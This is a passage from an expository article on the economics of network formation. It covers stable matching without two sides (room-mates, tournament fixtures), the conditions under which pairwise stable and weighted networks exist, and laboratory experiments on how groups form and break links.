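Only the network with both contracts is defection-free. A shop that cancels alone falls from −2 to −3, and a shop without a contract can always get one. But the two shops could cancel together and get 0 each. Brânzei and colleagues use a version of setwise stability that allows such joint cancellations, and no matching satisfies it under neutral expectations. As in the co-author model, the shops would face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because once both had cancelled, either could sign a new contract and get 1.

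An optimistic shop would even cancel its contract alone, hoping that the other contract would end too. That hope is unreasonable here, since the supplier and the other shop both benefit from keeping their contract.

With additive payoffs of this kind, a link is worth the same to a player whatever other links exist, so a defection-free network always exists. We can easily find one by linking exactly those pairs in which both players gain from their link. No player then wants to cut a link, and in every unlinked pair at least one player would not gain from linking. Effects on third parties don't influence which links form, even when those effects are very harmful.

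The test for groups is much harder to apply. Brânzei and colleagues prove that deciding whether any matching passes it, under neutral expectations, is NP-hard. They do this by translating the knapsack problem (choosing valuable items that fit into a limited space) into a matching market. Even checking a single matching is hard in a similar sense, because there are so many possible groups.

The defection-free condition takes the neutral view further than they do. It assumes that outsiders don't react and that each member of a pair also ignores any links the other would drop. This is why rings survive in the job-offer game.

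Additive payoffs leave out crowding, where a contact becomes less useful as they take on more contacts. When a link's value depends on the partner's other links, a defection-free network may not exist, so each model needs its own existence proof, like the one Dwork and colleagues gave for the job-offer game.

Some externalities are easier to handle in very large markets. According to Greinecker and Vocke, earlier work by Greinecker and Kah allows for externalities in large markets where each person has one partner, and Carmona and Laohakunakorn extended the model of Che and colleagues, in which firms hire many workers, to include externalities. If a firm cares about the total number of workers its competitors employ, for example, one pair's decision has almost no effect on that number, so the pair can safely ignore how others will react. Crowding doesn't fade as the market grows, because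 a contact with three other contacts still has three people to share offers with, whether the population is a hundred or a million.

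## Room-mates and tournament fixtures: matching without two sides

Deferred acceptance needs two sides, one to make offers and one to answer them. Friends, co-authors and professional contacts don't divide this way. The closest matching problem is pairing up room-mates, which Gale and Shapley described alongside the marriage problem. They used a four-person example to show that it may have no stable solution.

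### Four people and two rooms

Anna, Beth, Cora and Dina have to share two double rooms. Anna, Beth and Cora rank each other in a cycle, and all three rank Dina last:

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Anna | Beth, Cora, Dina |
| Beth | Cora, Anna, Dina |
| Cora | Anna, Beth, Dina |
| Dina | Any order |

There are only three ways to fill the rooms:

| Rooms | Blocking pair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
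| Anna and Beth, Cora and Dina | Beth and Cora | Beth likes Cora best, and Cora wants to get away from Dina |
| Beth and Cora, Anna and Dina | Cora and Anna | Cora likes Anna best, and Anna wants to get away from Dina |
| Anna and Cora, Beth and Dina | Anna and Beth | Anna likes Beth best, and Beth wants to get away from Dina |

Whoever shares with Dina wants to leave, and one of the other two always likes that person best. In each row, when the blocking pair moves in together, the other two people are left to share. This produces the next row, and the last row leads back to the first.

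To treat this as a network, suppose that a first-choice room-mate is worth 3, a second choice 2, a third choice 1 and a room alone 0, while having two room-mates is worth −10 and having three is worth −20. Then none of the 64 possible networks is a defection-free pairwise Nash equilibrium. If somebody has more than one room-mate, that person gains by leaving one. If nobody has more than one but some people are alone, at least two are alone, and they gain by moving in together. The only other networks are the three pairings, and each has a blocking pair.

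As in the marriage market, though, every pairing is a pairwise Nash equilibrium and therefore pairwise stable. Leaving a room-mate would lower a person's payoff to 0, and taking a second would lower it to −10.

The payoffs in the room-mates problem are simple, since each person wants one partner and cares only about who it is. In the co-author model, by contrast, the lack of a stable network when linked pairs may act together depends on how busy other people are.

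### Odd cycles

A hundred people can pair up in about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ ways, so checking them all is infeasible. In 1985 Robert Irving published an algorithm that finds a stable matching or shows that none exists, in time that grows at most with the square of the number of people. *On a generalization of the stable roommates problem* (Cechlárová and Fleiner, 2003) describes a two-phase version of the algorithm.

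In the first phase, people propose to their favourites. Anna proposes to Beth, Beth to Cora, and Cora to Anna. Each now has a proposal from somebody she prefers to Dina, so the algorithm rules out all links to Dina.

The second phase follows the consequences of a rejection. If Anna turned down Cora, Cora would turn to Beth, who would then turn down Anna. Anna would turn to Cora, who would turn down Beth, and Beth would turn to Anna. Usually the links that people drop differ from the ones they form, and the algorithm deletes the dropped links and carries on. Here the three dropped links are the same as the three new ones. Cechlárová and Fleiner prove that this happens only when the links form a cycle of odd length, and that no stable matching then exists. In a two-sided market, every cycle alternates between the sides and therefore has even length, so the algorithm never fails for this reason.

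Jimmy Tan proved in 1991 that a stable arrangement always exists if people may divide their time equally between two partners. Anna, Beth and Cora would each spend half their time with each of the other two, and Dina would be alone. Anna would like more time with Beth, but Beth would have to give up time with Cora, whom she prefers. The same is true of Beth with Cora, and of Cora with Anna.

Glitzner and Manlove (2025) explain in *Unsolvability and Beyond in Many-to-Many Non-bipartite Stable Matching* that all such arrangements in a given market contain the same odd cycles. A stable matching without divided time exists exactly when none of these cycles has three or more members. Such a cycle is therefore a short proof that no such matching exists. One possible remedy is to remove one person from each of these cycles. If Anna finds somewhere else to live, Beth and Cora can share and Dina can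 live alone.

Glitzner and Manlove note that large groups are unlikely to have a stable matching. But in simulations reported in *Non-Bipartite Stable Matching and Beyond* (Glitzner, 2026), removing 1% of the people was typically enough to make a stable matching possible.

If nobody can be removed, a housing office might settle for a matching with little instability. Each of the three pairings above has only one blocking pair. But in general it is NP-complete to decide whether a matching exists in which nobody belongs to more than one blocking pair, so no known algorithm is fast for every large market.

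### Several partners each

Chess players at a club usually want more than one opponent. In *The stable fixtures problem* (2007), Robert Irving and Sandy Scott let each player set a maximum number of opponents. Two players who are not due to meet form a blocking pair if each either has room for another opponent or prefers the other to their least-liked assigned opponent.

As with firms and workers, this is the defection-free condition under suitable payoffs. An example is a payoff to which each opponent up to the player's limit adds a positive amount, with better-liked opponents adding more, and from which each opponent beyond the limit subtracts a large amount.

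Higher limits don't remove the problem of odd cycles. Glitzner and Manlove give an example with five players:

| Player | Maximum opponents | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Leo | 2 | Mia, Olga, Noel, Paul |
| Mia | 2 | Olga, Noel, Leo, Paul |
| Noel | 2 | Leo, Paul, Mia, Olga |
| Olga | 2 | Noel, Leo, Mia, Paul |
| Paul | 1 | Noel, Leo, Mia, Olga |

Any stable schedule must include Leo against Olga, since each is among the other's two favourites. It must also include Noel against Paul, because Paul likes Noel best and Noel likes Paul second best.

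Noel then has one place left, and Olga can't have it, because Noel would rather play Mia, and Mia always wants to play Noel, one of her two favourites. So Olga still has a place after Leo, and Mia, who likes Olga best, takes it. Leo, Mia and Noel now have one place left each. Leo prefers Mia to Noel, Mia prefers Noel to Leo, and Noel prefers Leo to Mia, so no schedule is stable, just as with Anna, Beth and Cora.

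If Leo agrees to play three opponents instead of two, he can meet both Mia and Noel. Mia would still rather play Noel than Leo, but Noel now has his two favourites and refuses, so the schedule is stable. Gergely Csáji proves in *Near-Feasible Solutions to Complex Stable Matching Problems* (2025) that a stable schedule can always be reached by changing each player's limit by at most one, with the total of all the limits staying the same or rising by one. His algorithm finds the changes in polynomial time, but the players must still be willing to accept them.

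Simply raising limits is not a reliable remedy. In simulations, Glitzner and Manlove found that higher limits did not always make a stable schedule more likely. One of their examples shows how an extra place can upset a matching. Four players, each with room for one opponent, have these rankings:

| Player | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 3 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 4 |
| 3 | 4, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 2 |

This cycle has even length, and there are two stable matchings, {12, 34} and {14, 23}. If player 1 can take a second opponent, {12, 34} is no longer stable, because player 1 can add player 4 without dropping player 2, and player 4 prefers player 1 to player 3. The matching {14, 23} remains stable because neither player 2 nor player 3 would switch to player 1. Player 2 already has their favourite, and player 3 prefers player 2 to player 1.

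Cechlárová and Fleiner study the same problem under the name stable b-matching, where b is each player's limit. They also allow two players to have several different links, such as a weekly chess game and a bridge partnership, and each player ranks the activities as well as the partners.

Cechlárová and Fleiner reduce this problem to the room-mates problem by replacing each possible link with a small network of six dummy players, who want one partner each. Every link then has a dummy on at least one end, so a player who wants two opponents can safely be replaced with two copies who want one each. Without the dummies, if Leo and Mia both had two copies, the method could match both of Leo's copies with Mia's and give the pair two games instead of one. Copying is safe without dummies when colleges admit students, because each student has only one place.

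Their extension of Irving's algorithm finds a stable b-matching or reports that none exists, in time at most proportional to the square of the number of possible links. According to Glitzner and Manlove, the time for Irving and Scott's algorithm grows with the square of the number of players, which is a much better guarantee. With 100 players there are 4,950 possible links, so the square is about 24.5 million for links and 10,000 for players. These figures are not running times, because both bounds leave out constant factors.

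Both algorithms therefore determine quickly whether a stable matching exists, but there may not be one. In a two-sided market where everyone ranks partners individually, a stable matching always exists, and each side has one that is best for all its members. Without sides, no group is guaranteed such a matching by proposing.

### When a pairwise stable network exists

The four room-mates always have a pairwise stable network, but Jackson's four traders do not, because the traders can go round a cycle of networks by changing one link at a time, and each change benefits everyone who has to agree to it.

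A smaller cycle needs only two possible links. Suppose a bistro can hire a singer and a rival café can hire a pianist, and both musicians always want the work. The bistro wants to keep up with the café, so it gains 1 from live music if the café has it too and loses 1 if not. The café wants to be different, so it gains 1 from live music if the bistro has none and loses 1 if it does. If neither has music, the café hires the pianist. The bistro then hires the singer, the café dismisses the pianist, and the bistro dismisses the singer, which returns them to the start, so none of the four possible networks is pairwise stable.

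Economists call a sequence of such changes an improving path. There are finitely many networks, so a path that never ends must revisit one. If no cycle is possible, every improving path ends, and it can end only at a pairwise stable network. *The Existence of Pairwise Stable Networks* (Jackson and Watts, 2001) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for ruling out cycles.

Cycles are impossible exactly when one can give each network a score that rises with every improving step. A network with the highest score is then pairwise stable. Finding such a score can be difficult, but some payoffs provide one directly. *Building social networks under consent* reports a result by Subhadip Chakrabarti and Gilles that a pairwise stable network exists if payoffs have an ordinal potential. An ordinal potential is a function of the network that rises when a link is added if and only if the link benefits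 the players at its two ends. For example, if players share the network's total value equally, that total is an ordinal potential.

This is a strong requirement, because both ends must always agree about whether a link is worth having, and the bistro and the singer often disagree. A stable network can also exist when other networks form a cycle. In *The Evolution of Social and Economic Networks*, Jackson and Watts (2002) study which of the stable networks and cycles a society tends to reach when links change over time with some randomness. In some cases it reaches inefficient networks even though efficient ones are also stable.

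Sadler and Golub prove that a pairwise stable network exists under a different condition, convexity in links. Roughly, it means that a link worth having is still worth having after other links form. Players can then start from the empty network and add links that both players want until no such links are left, and nobody will regret an earlier one. This produces the smallest pairwise stable network. Starting from the complete network and cutting unwanted links produces the largest.

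The workshop owner who needs both a supplier and a customer fits this condition, because the second link is worth more than the first. The smallest pairwise stable network has a single link, between the supplier and the customer, and the largest is the complete network. Sadler and Golub add that the smallest network also remains stable when players can cut several links at once, though the largest does not in the workshop example.

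These results don't carry over to the defection-free condition. Among the four room-mates, improving paths that change one link at a time never cycle. People with too many room-mates leave some of them, people who are alone move in together, and then the path ends. The cycle appears only when Beth can leave Anna and join Cora in the same move.

### Links of variable strength

The bistro and the café could also have music on only some evenings. Let x be the share of evenings on which the singer works and y the share on which the pianist does, and suppose the bistro gets x(2y − 1) and the café gets y(1 − 2x). These formulas give the same payoffs as before when x and y are 0 or 1. If both places have music on half of the evenings, neither gains by changing its share, and the arrangement is stable.

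Philippe Bich and Lisa Morhaim prove a general result of this kind in *On the Existence of Pairwise Stable Weighted Networks*. Each link has a strength between 0 and 1. A network is pairwise stable if nobody gains by weakening one of their links and no two people both gain by strengthening the link between them. Such a network exists if payoffs are continuous, so that a small change in a link's strength never makes a payoff jump, and if nobody's payoff falls and then rises again as a single link strengthens.

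*A Unified Framework for Weighted Hypergraphic Networks and Fractional Matching* (Castera, Fixary and Laraki, 2026) adds a limit on the total time each person can spend and lets links join more than two people. Its first notion of stability still considers one link at a time, and a stable network still exists under Bich and Morhaim's two conditions.

Pairwise stability has the same weakness here as it does for co-authors with limited time. It doesn't allow two people who would both gain by working together to start if one of them must first cut back on another link.

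A stronger notion that Castera and colleagues call full stability removes this restriction. For links between two people, a network that respects everyone's limits is fully stable if it meets two requirements:

- Nobody gains by weakening any number of their own links.
- No two people can both gain by strengthening the link between them, or leaving it as it is, while weakening any of their other links, unless the result would exceed somebody's time limit.

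This resembles the defection-free condition, but each person counts the other's cuts as well as their own, and two people who are already linked may cut other links together. These differences disappear when people care only about their own links. Castera and colleagues prove that if payoffs are also linear, so that each extra hour with a given partner is worth the same, full stability is the same as stability in fractional matching, where people divide their time between partners.

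Full stability is much harder to guarantee. The table below covers links between two people. A payoff is "separable" if it is a sum of amounts, one for each link, and each amount depends only on that link's strength.

| Time limits | Who can link | Payoffs | Fully stable network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone | Separable and continuous, with no dip as a link strengthens; other people's links do no harm | Always exists |
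| None | Two sides only | Linear, but other people's links can do harm | May not exist |
| Any | Two sides only | Separable and continuous, with constant or diminishing returns; other people's links do no harm | Always exists |
| One unit each | Anyone | Linear; only a player's own links matter | Always exists |
| One unit each | Anyone | Separable, with increasing returns; only a player's own links matter | May not exist |

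The first row has a simple solution, in which each link takes the lower of the two strengths that the people it connects would choose. If one friend wants to meet for two hours a week and the other for five, they meet for two.

For the second row, Castera and colleagues use three players and two possible links. At full strength, the link between players 1 and 2 lowers player 1's payoff by 1 and raises player 2's by 2. The link between players 2 and 3 raises each of their payoffs by 1 but lowers player 1's by 2.

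| Links | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {23} | −2 | 1 | 1 | Players 1 and 2 link, and player 2 leaves player 3 |
| {12} | −1 | 2 | 0 | Players 2 and 3 link again |
| {12, 23} | −3 | 3 | 1 | Player 1 leaves player 2 |

Weaker links don't help, because player 1 always gains by weakening the link to player 2, and players 2 and 3 always gain by strengthening theirs. Only {23} could be fully stable, and it is merely defection-free. Under defection-freeness, player 1 assumes that player 2 would keep the link to player 3, and so expects to fall from −2 to −3. This caution is justified, because player 2 does go back to player 3 at the first opportunity.

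The last two rows show when sharing time solves the room-mates problem. Suppose that Anna, Beth and Cora each value spending all their time with their favourite at 1.25 and with their second choice at 1. With linear payoffs, each gets 1.125 if they divide their time equally between the other two. Anna would gain by spending all her time with Beth, but Beth would refuse because her payoff would fall to 1.

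Suppose instead that spending half their time with a favourite is worth only 0.25 to each person, perhaps because writing a novel together needs their full attention. Dividing their time equally then gives each of them 0.75. Anna and Beth would both gain by working only with each other, which gives Anna 1.25 and Beth 1. Beth would then leave to work with Cora, and Cora would leave to work with Anna, as in the original problem. Castera and colleagues use payoffs with this pattern to prove that no division of time is fully stable.

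For two-sided markets, they find a fully stable network with an extended version of deferred acceptance. People on one side propose how to divide their time, and people on the other side cut back any links they want less of. Nobody may later raise a link above its reduced level. The proposers then divide their remaining time, and the process repeats.

The strengths always converge, though this may take infinitely many rounds. If all the limits are whole numbers and the value of a link changes at a constant rate between one whole number and the next, the procedure can use only whole numbers and finishes in finitely many rounds. It therefore also covers ordinary matching between firms and workers when, for example, a worker's second day at a firm is worth less than the first. Castera and colleagues leave open whether diminishing returns are enough to guarantee a fully stable network when people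 have limited time and are not divided into two sides.

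## Laboratory groups that form and break links

People would not leave a stable network once they reached it, but they may never reach one. To find out whether they do, economists have used models in which links change step by step and laboratory experiments in which people earn money from the links they form.

### Where step-by-step change leads

Jackson and Watts study improving paths, which change one link at a time and end at a pairwise stable network unless they cycle. This is a weak prediction for a marriage market because such a path can end with Frank married to Helen and Hugo to Fiona.

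In *Random Paths to Stability in Two-Sided Matching*, Roth and Vande Vate (1990) studied a process in which, at each stage, a randomly chosen blocking pair marry and leave any current partners. This is the larger step on which stable matching is based. They proved that the process reaches a stable matching with probability 1 from any initial matching.

The order of marriages has to be random, because blocking pairs who marry in an unlucky order can go round in circles. Donald Knuth gave an example in 1976, and it can also happen in Gale and Shapley's market with three stable matchings:

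| Man | Ranking | Woman | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Rosa, Sara, Tina | Rosa | Ben, Carl, Adam |
| Ben | Sara, Tina, Rosa | Sara | Carl, Adam, Ben |
| Carl | Tina, Rosa, Sara | Tina | Adam, Ben, Carl |

Suppose that Adam is married to Rosa, Ben to Tina and Carl to Sara. Each new couple below is a blocking pair when they marry:

| Step | New couple | Single afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carl and Rosa | Adam and Sara |
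| 2 | Ben and Sara | Adam and Tina |
| 3 | Adam and Tina | Nobody |
| 4 | Adam and Sara | Ben and Tina |
| 5 | Carl and Tina | Ben and Rosa |
| 6 | Ben and Rosa | Nobody |
| 7 | Ben and Tina | Carl and Rosa |
| 8 | Adam and Rosa | Carl and Sara |
| 9 | Carl and Sara | Nobody |

Step 9 restores the original marriages. But after step 1, Adam and Sara could marry each other instead. Everybody would then have their second choice, and the matching would be stable. If every blocking pair is equally likely to marry next, the chance of completing the cycle by this route is only 1 in 729.

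Every unstable matching, including this one, can be turned into a stable one by letting blocking pairs marry in a suitable order. Assume for simplicity that everybody prefers any partner to being single, and imagine a room that contains no blocking pairs and nobody with a spouse outside. At first the room is empty. If a woman outside forms a blocking pair with a man inside, she enters and marries her favourite among the men there who prefer her to their current situation. Any wife he leaves then chooses in the same way from the men in the room, and so on. Each marriage makes one man better off and no other man in the room worse off, so the chain must end, and when it does, the room contains no blocking pairs.

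A man who enters does the same with the roles reversed. If both members of every remaining blocking pair are outside the room, one such pair marries and enters together. The room fills until no blocking pairs remain. Since there are finitely many matchings and a path leads from each to a stable one, a process that picks blocking pairs at random eventually reaches a stable matching with probability one.

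### Mistakes and long delays

Jackson and Watts also let people make occasional mistakes, so that a link sometimes forms or breaks even though this harms the people who change it. The process then never settles permanently, so they look for the networks it keeps returning to when mistakes are very rare. According to Rudov's *Fragile Stable Matchings* (2024), their results select exactly the stable matchings in a marriage market and don't favour one over another.

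This result requires that two people can leave their spouses and marry in one move. Suppose instead that only one link can change at a time, and that Frank is married to Helen and Fiona to Hugo. If Frank and Fiona marry by mistake, each has two spouses and gains by leaving one. They can leave Helen and Hugo, who then marry each other, and everybody has their favourite. But if Frank and Helen then marry by mistake, Frank can leave Fiona and Helen can leave Hugo. Once Fiona and Hugo marry, the four are back in the original matching. They therefore keep moving between these two matchings, however rare mistakes are.

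Pongou and Serrano also add mistakes to their process for people with several partners. Without mistakes, the networks at which the process stops are exactly the defection-free ones. In the example with two men who each want two partners and two women who each want one, there are four such networks. Each man has one partner in two of them, and one man has both women in the other two.

Which of the four networks last longest depends on what makes an indifferent woman switch men. If she more readily leaves a man who has another partner, perhaps because he has less time for her, each man has one partner nearly all the time. If she more readily leaves a man who has only her, one man usually has both women. Assuming that everybody is equally likely to make mistakes does not narrow down the four networks.

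A process that is certain to reach a stable matching may still take a very long time. Rudov proves that adding a few people to a market with only one stable matching can make this time grow exponentially with the size of the market. In the enlarged market, most matchings along the way have many more blocking pairs that lead away from stability than towards it.

The wait is much shorter if all firms rank workers the same way and all workers rank firms the same way. The best firm and worker then stay together once they meet, after which the second-best firm and worker do the same, and so on down the ranking.

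Rudov shows that a market one blocking pair away from a stable matching can end up at a quite different one. The exception is a market containing a group whose members can pair up stably in more than one way and, once paired, prefer their partners to anyone outside. For example, if everyone in Los Angeles prefers anyone else there to anyone in New York, stable couples in Los Angeles never break up, so the market can't reach a stable matching that pairs them differently. In Rudov's simulations, such groups are rare in large random markets. So even if a clearinghouse chooses the best stable matching for doctors, a few broken contracts may eventually lead to the best one for hospitals.

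### Holding back because of what comes next

In all these processes, people look only at the immediate result of a change. Somebody who thinks further ahead may refuse a link that would benefit them at first. Player 2 might do so in the trading example, and so might Omar and Petra before they start a project together. Economists call people myopic if they ignore how others will react and farsighted if they anticipate it.

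Teteryatnikova and Tremewan (2019), in *Myopic and farsighted stability in network formation games*, tested myopic and farsighted behaviour with 144 subjects in Vienna, 72 in each of two games. Subjects played 20 rounds of 30 seconds in groups of three, with new groups and a randomly chosen starting network each round. A link formed when two players had clicked on each other, and either could break it with another click. Players could click at any time, and each second they earned points that depended on the current network.

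The two games differed only in the payoffs from networks with two links:

| Network | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| One link | 30 for each linked player, 6 for the third | 30 for each linked player, 6 for the third |
| Two links | 32 for the middle player, 17 for the others | 18 for the middle player, 24 for the others |
| Three links | 22 each | 22 each |

The empty network paid very little. Every other network paid the group a total of 66, so a wish to maximise its earnings could not explain why players preferred one of these networks to another.

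In the first game, only the complete network is pairwise stable. Suppose only players 1 and 2 are linked. Player 1 could get 32 instead of 30 by also linking to player 3, whose payoff would rise from 6 to 17. But players 2 and 3, with 17 each, would then gain by linking to each other, which would leave all three players with 22. A farsighted player 1 therefore turns down the link to player 3.

In the second game, only the networks with one link are pairwise stable, because a second link would immediately lower player 1's payoff from 30 to 18. The complete network is not pairwise stable, because player 1 can raise their payoff from 22 to 24 by cutting the link to player 2. Player 3 then has two links and a payoff of 18, and can get 30 by cutting either link. If player 3 cuts the link to player 2, player 1 also gets 30, but if player 3 cuts the link to player 1, player 1 gets only 6. Farsighted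 players therefore keep the complete network only if they are cautious enough to avoid that risk.

The table gives the chance that each kind of network was still in place a second later and its share of the playing time. The shares follow from the number of networks that Teteryatnikova and Tremewan observed and how long those networks lasted on average.

| Network | Still there a second later, first game | Share of time, first game | Still there a second later, second game | Share of time, second game |
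|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 33% | 2% | 29% | 2% |
| One link | 68% | 17% | 89% | 66% |
| Two links | 45% | 19% | 52% | 20% |
| Three links | 92% | 62% | 79% | 12% |

The pairwise stable networks were the most likely to survive in both games. Players earn the same from a one-link network in either game, but that network was much more likely to survive in the second, where adding a link brings no immediate gain. Most players therefore seem to respond mainly to what they would gain from the next step.

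Some players evidently looked further ahead. In the first game, networks with one link survived more often than those with two, and 4% of the one-link networks lasted at least 15 seconds, while no two-link network did. This may be partly because player 1 gains only 2 points by adding a link, which may hardly seem worth a click. But players who simply ignored a small gain should have become quicker to take it with practice. Instead, the survival rate rose from 63% in the first ten rounds to 74% in the last ten, as one would expect if players were learning what happened after they added a link.

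The experiment also gives evidence on whether two linked players can coordinate their cuts, as Nora and Omar would have to do to leave the complete co-author network. In both games, two players in the complete network could each cut their link to the third and raise their payoffs from 22 to 30. When two successive cuts reduced three links to one, the player who cut first ended up in the remaining pair only 42% of the time in the first game and 45% in the second, so that player's average payoff after both cuts was about 16 or 17, less than the original 22. Choosing the second link to cut at random would give 50%, so there is little sign of coordination. However, players had no way to commit in advance, and people who could sign a contract might do better.

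Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues (2016), in *Limited farsightedness in network formation*, found evidence against both complete myopia and perfect foresight. Neither pairwise stable networks nor networks that should withstand perfect foresight emerged if people who looked a little way ahead would leave them. How far ahead people had to think mattered more than whether a network was efficient. An earlier version, *Myopic or Farsighted?* (Mantovani, Kirchsteiger and colleagues, 2011), concluded more simply that the results supported foresight and strongly rejected myopia.

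The two experiments differ in ways that could affect how much foresight people show. Kirchsteiger and colleagues imposed a strict order of moves and paid only for the final network, which gives people a reason to think about where the process will end. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan paid every second, so a short-lived gain was worth something even if a loss followed. In Kirchsteiger and colleagues' design, every farsightedly stable network was also pairwise stable, whereas Teteryatnikova and Tremewan included some that would be stable only if people looked ahead.

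Limited foresight is plausible because the number of possible networks grows quickly with group size. Morbitzer and colleagues point out that five people can already form 34 differently shaped networks, and they argue that limited foresight can be a reasonable assumption even for small networks.

### Experiments with partner swaps

Teteryatnikova and Tremewan's games cannot distinguish pairwise stability from the defection-free condition, because the same networks satisfy both. A linked player who swaps one partner for another still gets 30 and so gains nothing. A direct test needs payoffs that make some swaps worthwhile and rules that let players drop an old partner while accepting a new one.

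Comola and Fafchamps (2017) ran such a test in *An Experimental Study on Decentralized Networked Markets*. Their main experiment had 144 students in Paris, in 24 groups of six. Each group played four games, for a total of 96. A player could have at most two partners at a time. The five possible partners were worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points to each player, with the values assigned at random, and a player's payoff was the total value of the partners they had at the end.

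Players took turns making offers. A player with two partners had to name one to drop before making an offer, and the computer cut that link only if the other player accepted. A player with two partners who received an offer also had to drop one to accept it. Two players could therefore each replace a partner worth 20 with one worth 40, without either having to leave a partner first and hope that the other would follow. A game ended after a full round with no changes, or after eight rounds.

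Comola and Fafchamps test a condition they call strong pairwise stability, a name they take from Paul Belleflamme and Francis Bloch. With these payoffs, it is the same as the defection-free condition.

Pairwise stability would hardly narrow down the outcome. Every partner is worth something, so nobody gains by cutting a link, and a player with two partners has no room for a third. Any network in which everybody has two partners is therefore pairwise stable, and there are 70 of these. Another 117 are pairwise stable because the only players with room for another partner are either one person or two people already linked to each other. All 187 are also pairwise Nash equilibria, but in each game Comola and Fafchamps chose payoffs for which only one or two networks were defection-free.

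Groups reached a defection-free network in 83 of the 96 games, or 86%. Over 96% of all final links were ones that a defection-free network would contain, compared with 37% when Comola and Fafchamps assigned everybody two partners at random. In the 13 games that did not reach such a network, the share was 70%. Seventy-nine groups had settled by the fourth round.

In half the games, players started with two randomly assigned partners each. Every such network is pairwise stable, so players who considered only one-link changes would have left the network unchanged. Instead, these groups reached defection-free networks about as often as groups that started without links. After controlling for whether a link belonged to the stable network, Comola and Fafchamps also found that assigned links were no more likely than others to survive.

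Players didn't need to know each other's payoffs to reach a stable network. Comola and Fafchamps report that groups reached one in 42 of the 48 games in which people saw only their own payoffs, and in 41 of the 48 in which they could look up everyone's. The extra information mainly saved time, because people made fewer offers that others were bound to reject.

Comola and Fafchamps simulated players who made and accepted every offer that would immediately raise their payoff. All the simulated games ended in a stable network, after 5.4 rounds on average, so foresight was not needed to reach one in this game, where nobody's payoff depended on links between other people. Real players who spent longer studying other people's payoffs were more likely to make moves that lowered their own payoffs. Comola and Fafchamps interpret this as overthinking, though some of these players may have been trying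 to plan ahead.

The most common mistake was refusing a good offer. Players received 2,305 offers and turned down 155 that would have raised their payoffs, including 94 when they had a free place. Comola and Fafchamps attribute some of these refusals to a reluctance to accept people who had been disloyal earlier in the game. This fits Richter and Rubinstein's concern about bad feeling, which payoffs in matching markets usually leave out. This reluctance did not prevent most groups from reaching a stable network, perhaps because the computer reshuffled players' labels after each game, so nobody could hold a grudge from one game to the next.

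Experiments with marriage markets have produced similar results. Comola and Fafchamps report that in a 2013 experiment by Federico Echenique and Leeat Yariv, in which everybody knew everyone else's preferences, 85% of outcomes were stable. According to Rudov, Echenique, Alejandro Robinson-Cortés and Yariv also found in a 2023 paper that stable outcomes are common. When there are several stable matchings, people most often reach one that is a compromise between the two sides. In the market of Adam, Ben, Carl, Rosa, Sara and Tina, that would be the matching giving everybody their second choice.

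These experiments start with nobody matched. Rudov's simulations suggest that a market disturbed after it has settled can take a very long time to recover, so the high success rates in the laboratory may not carry over to large markets where people keep arriving and leaving.

Comola and Fafchamps also made the task easier by using only payoffs for which a stable network existed. Of the 500 sets of payoffs they drew at random, 8% had no stable network, because people who are not divided into two sides can face the same kind of cycle as Anna, Beth and Cora. The rule that an old link ends only when the new one begins may also have helped, since employees who must resign before they secure a new job may stay in jobs they would rather change.
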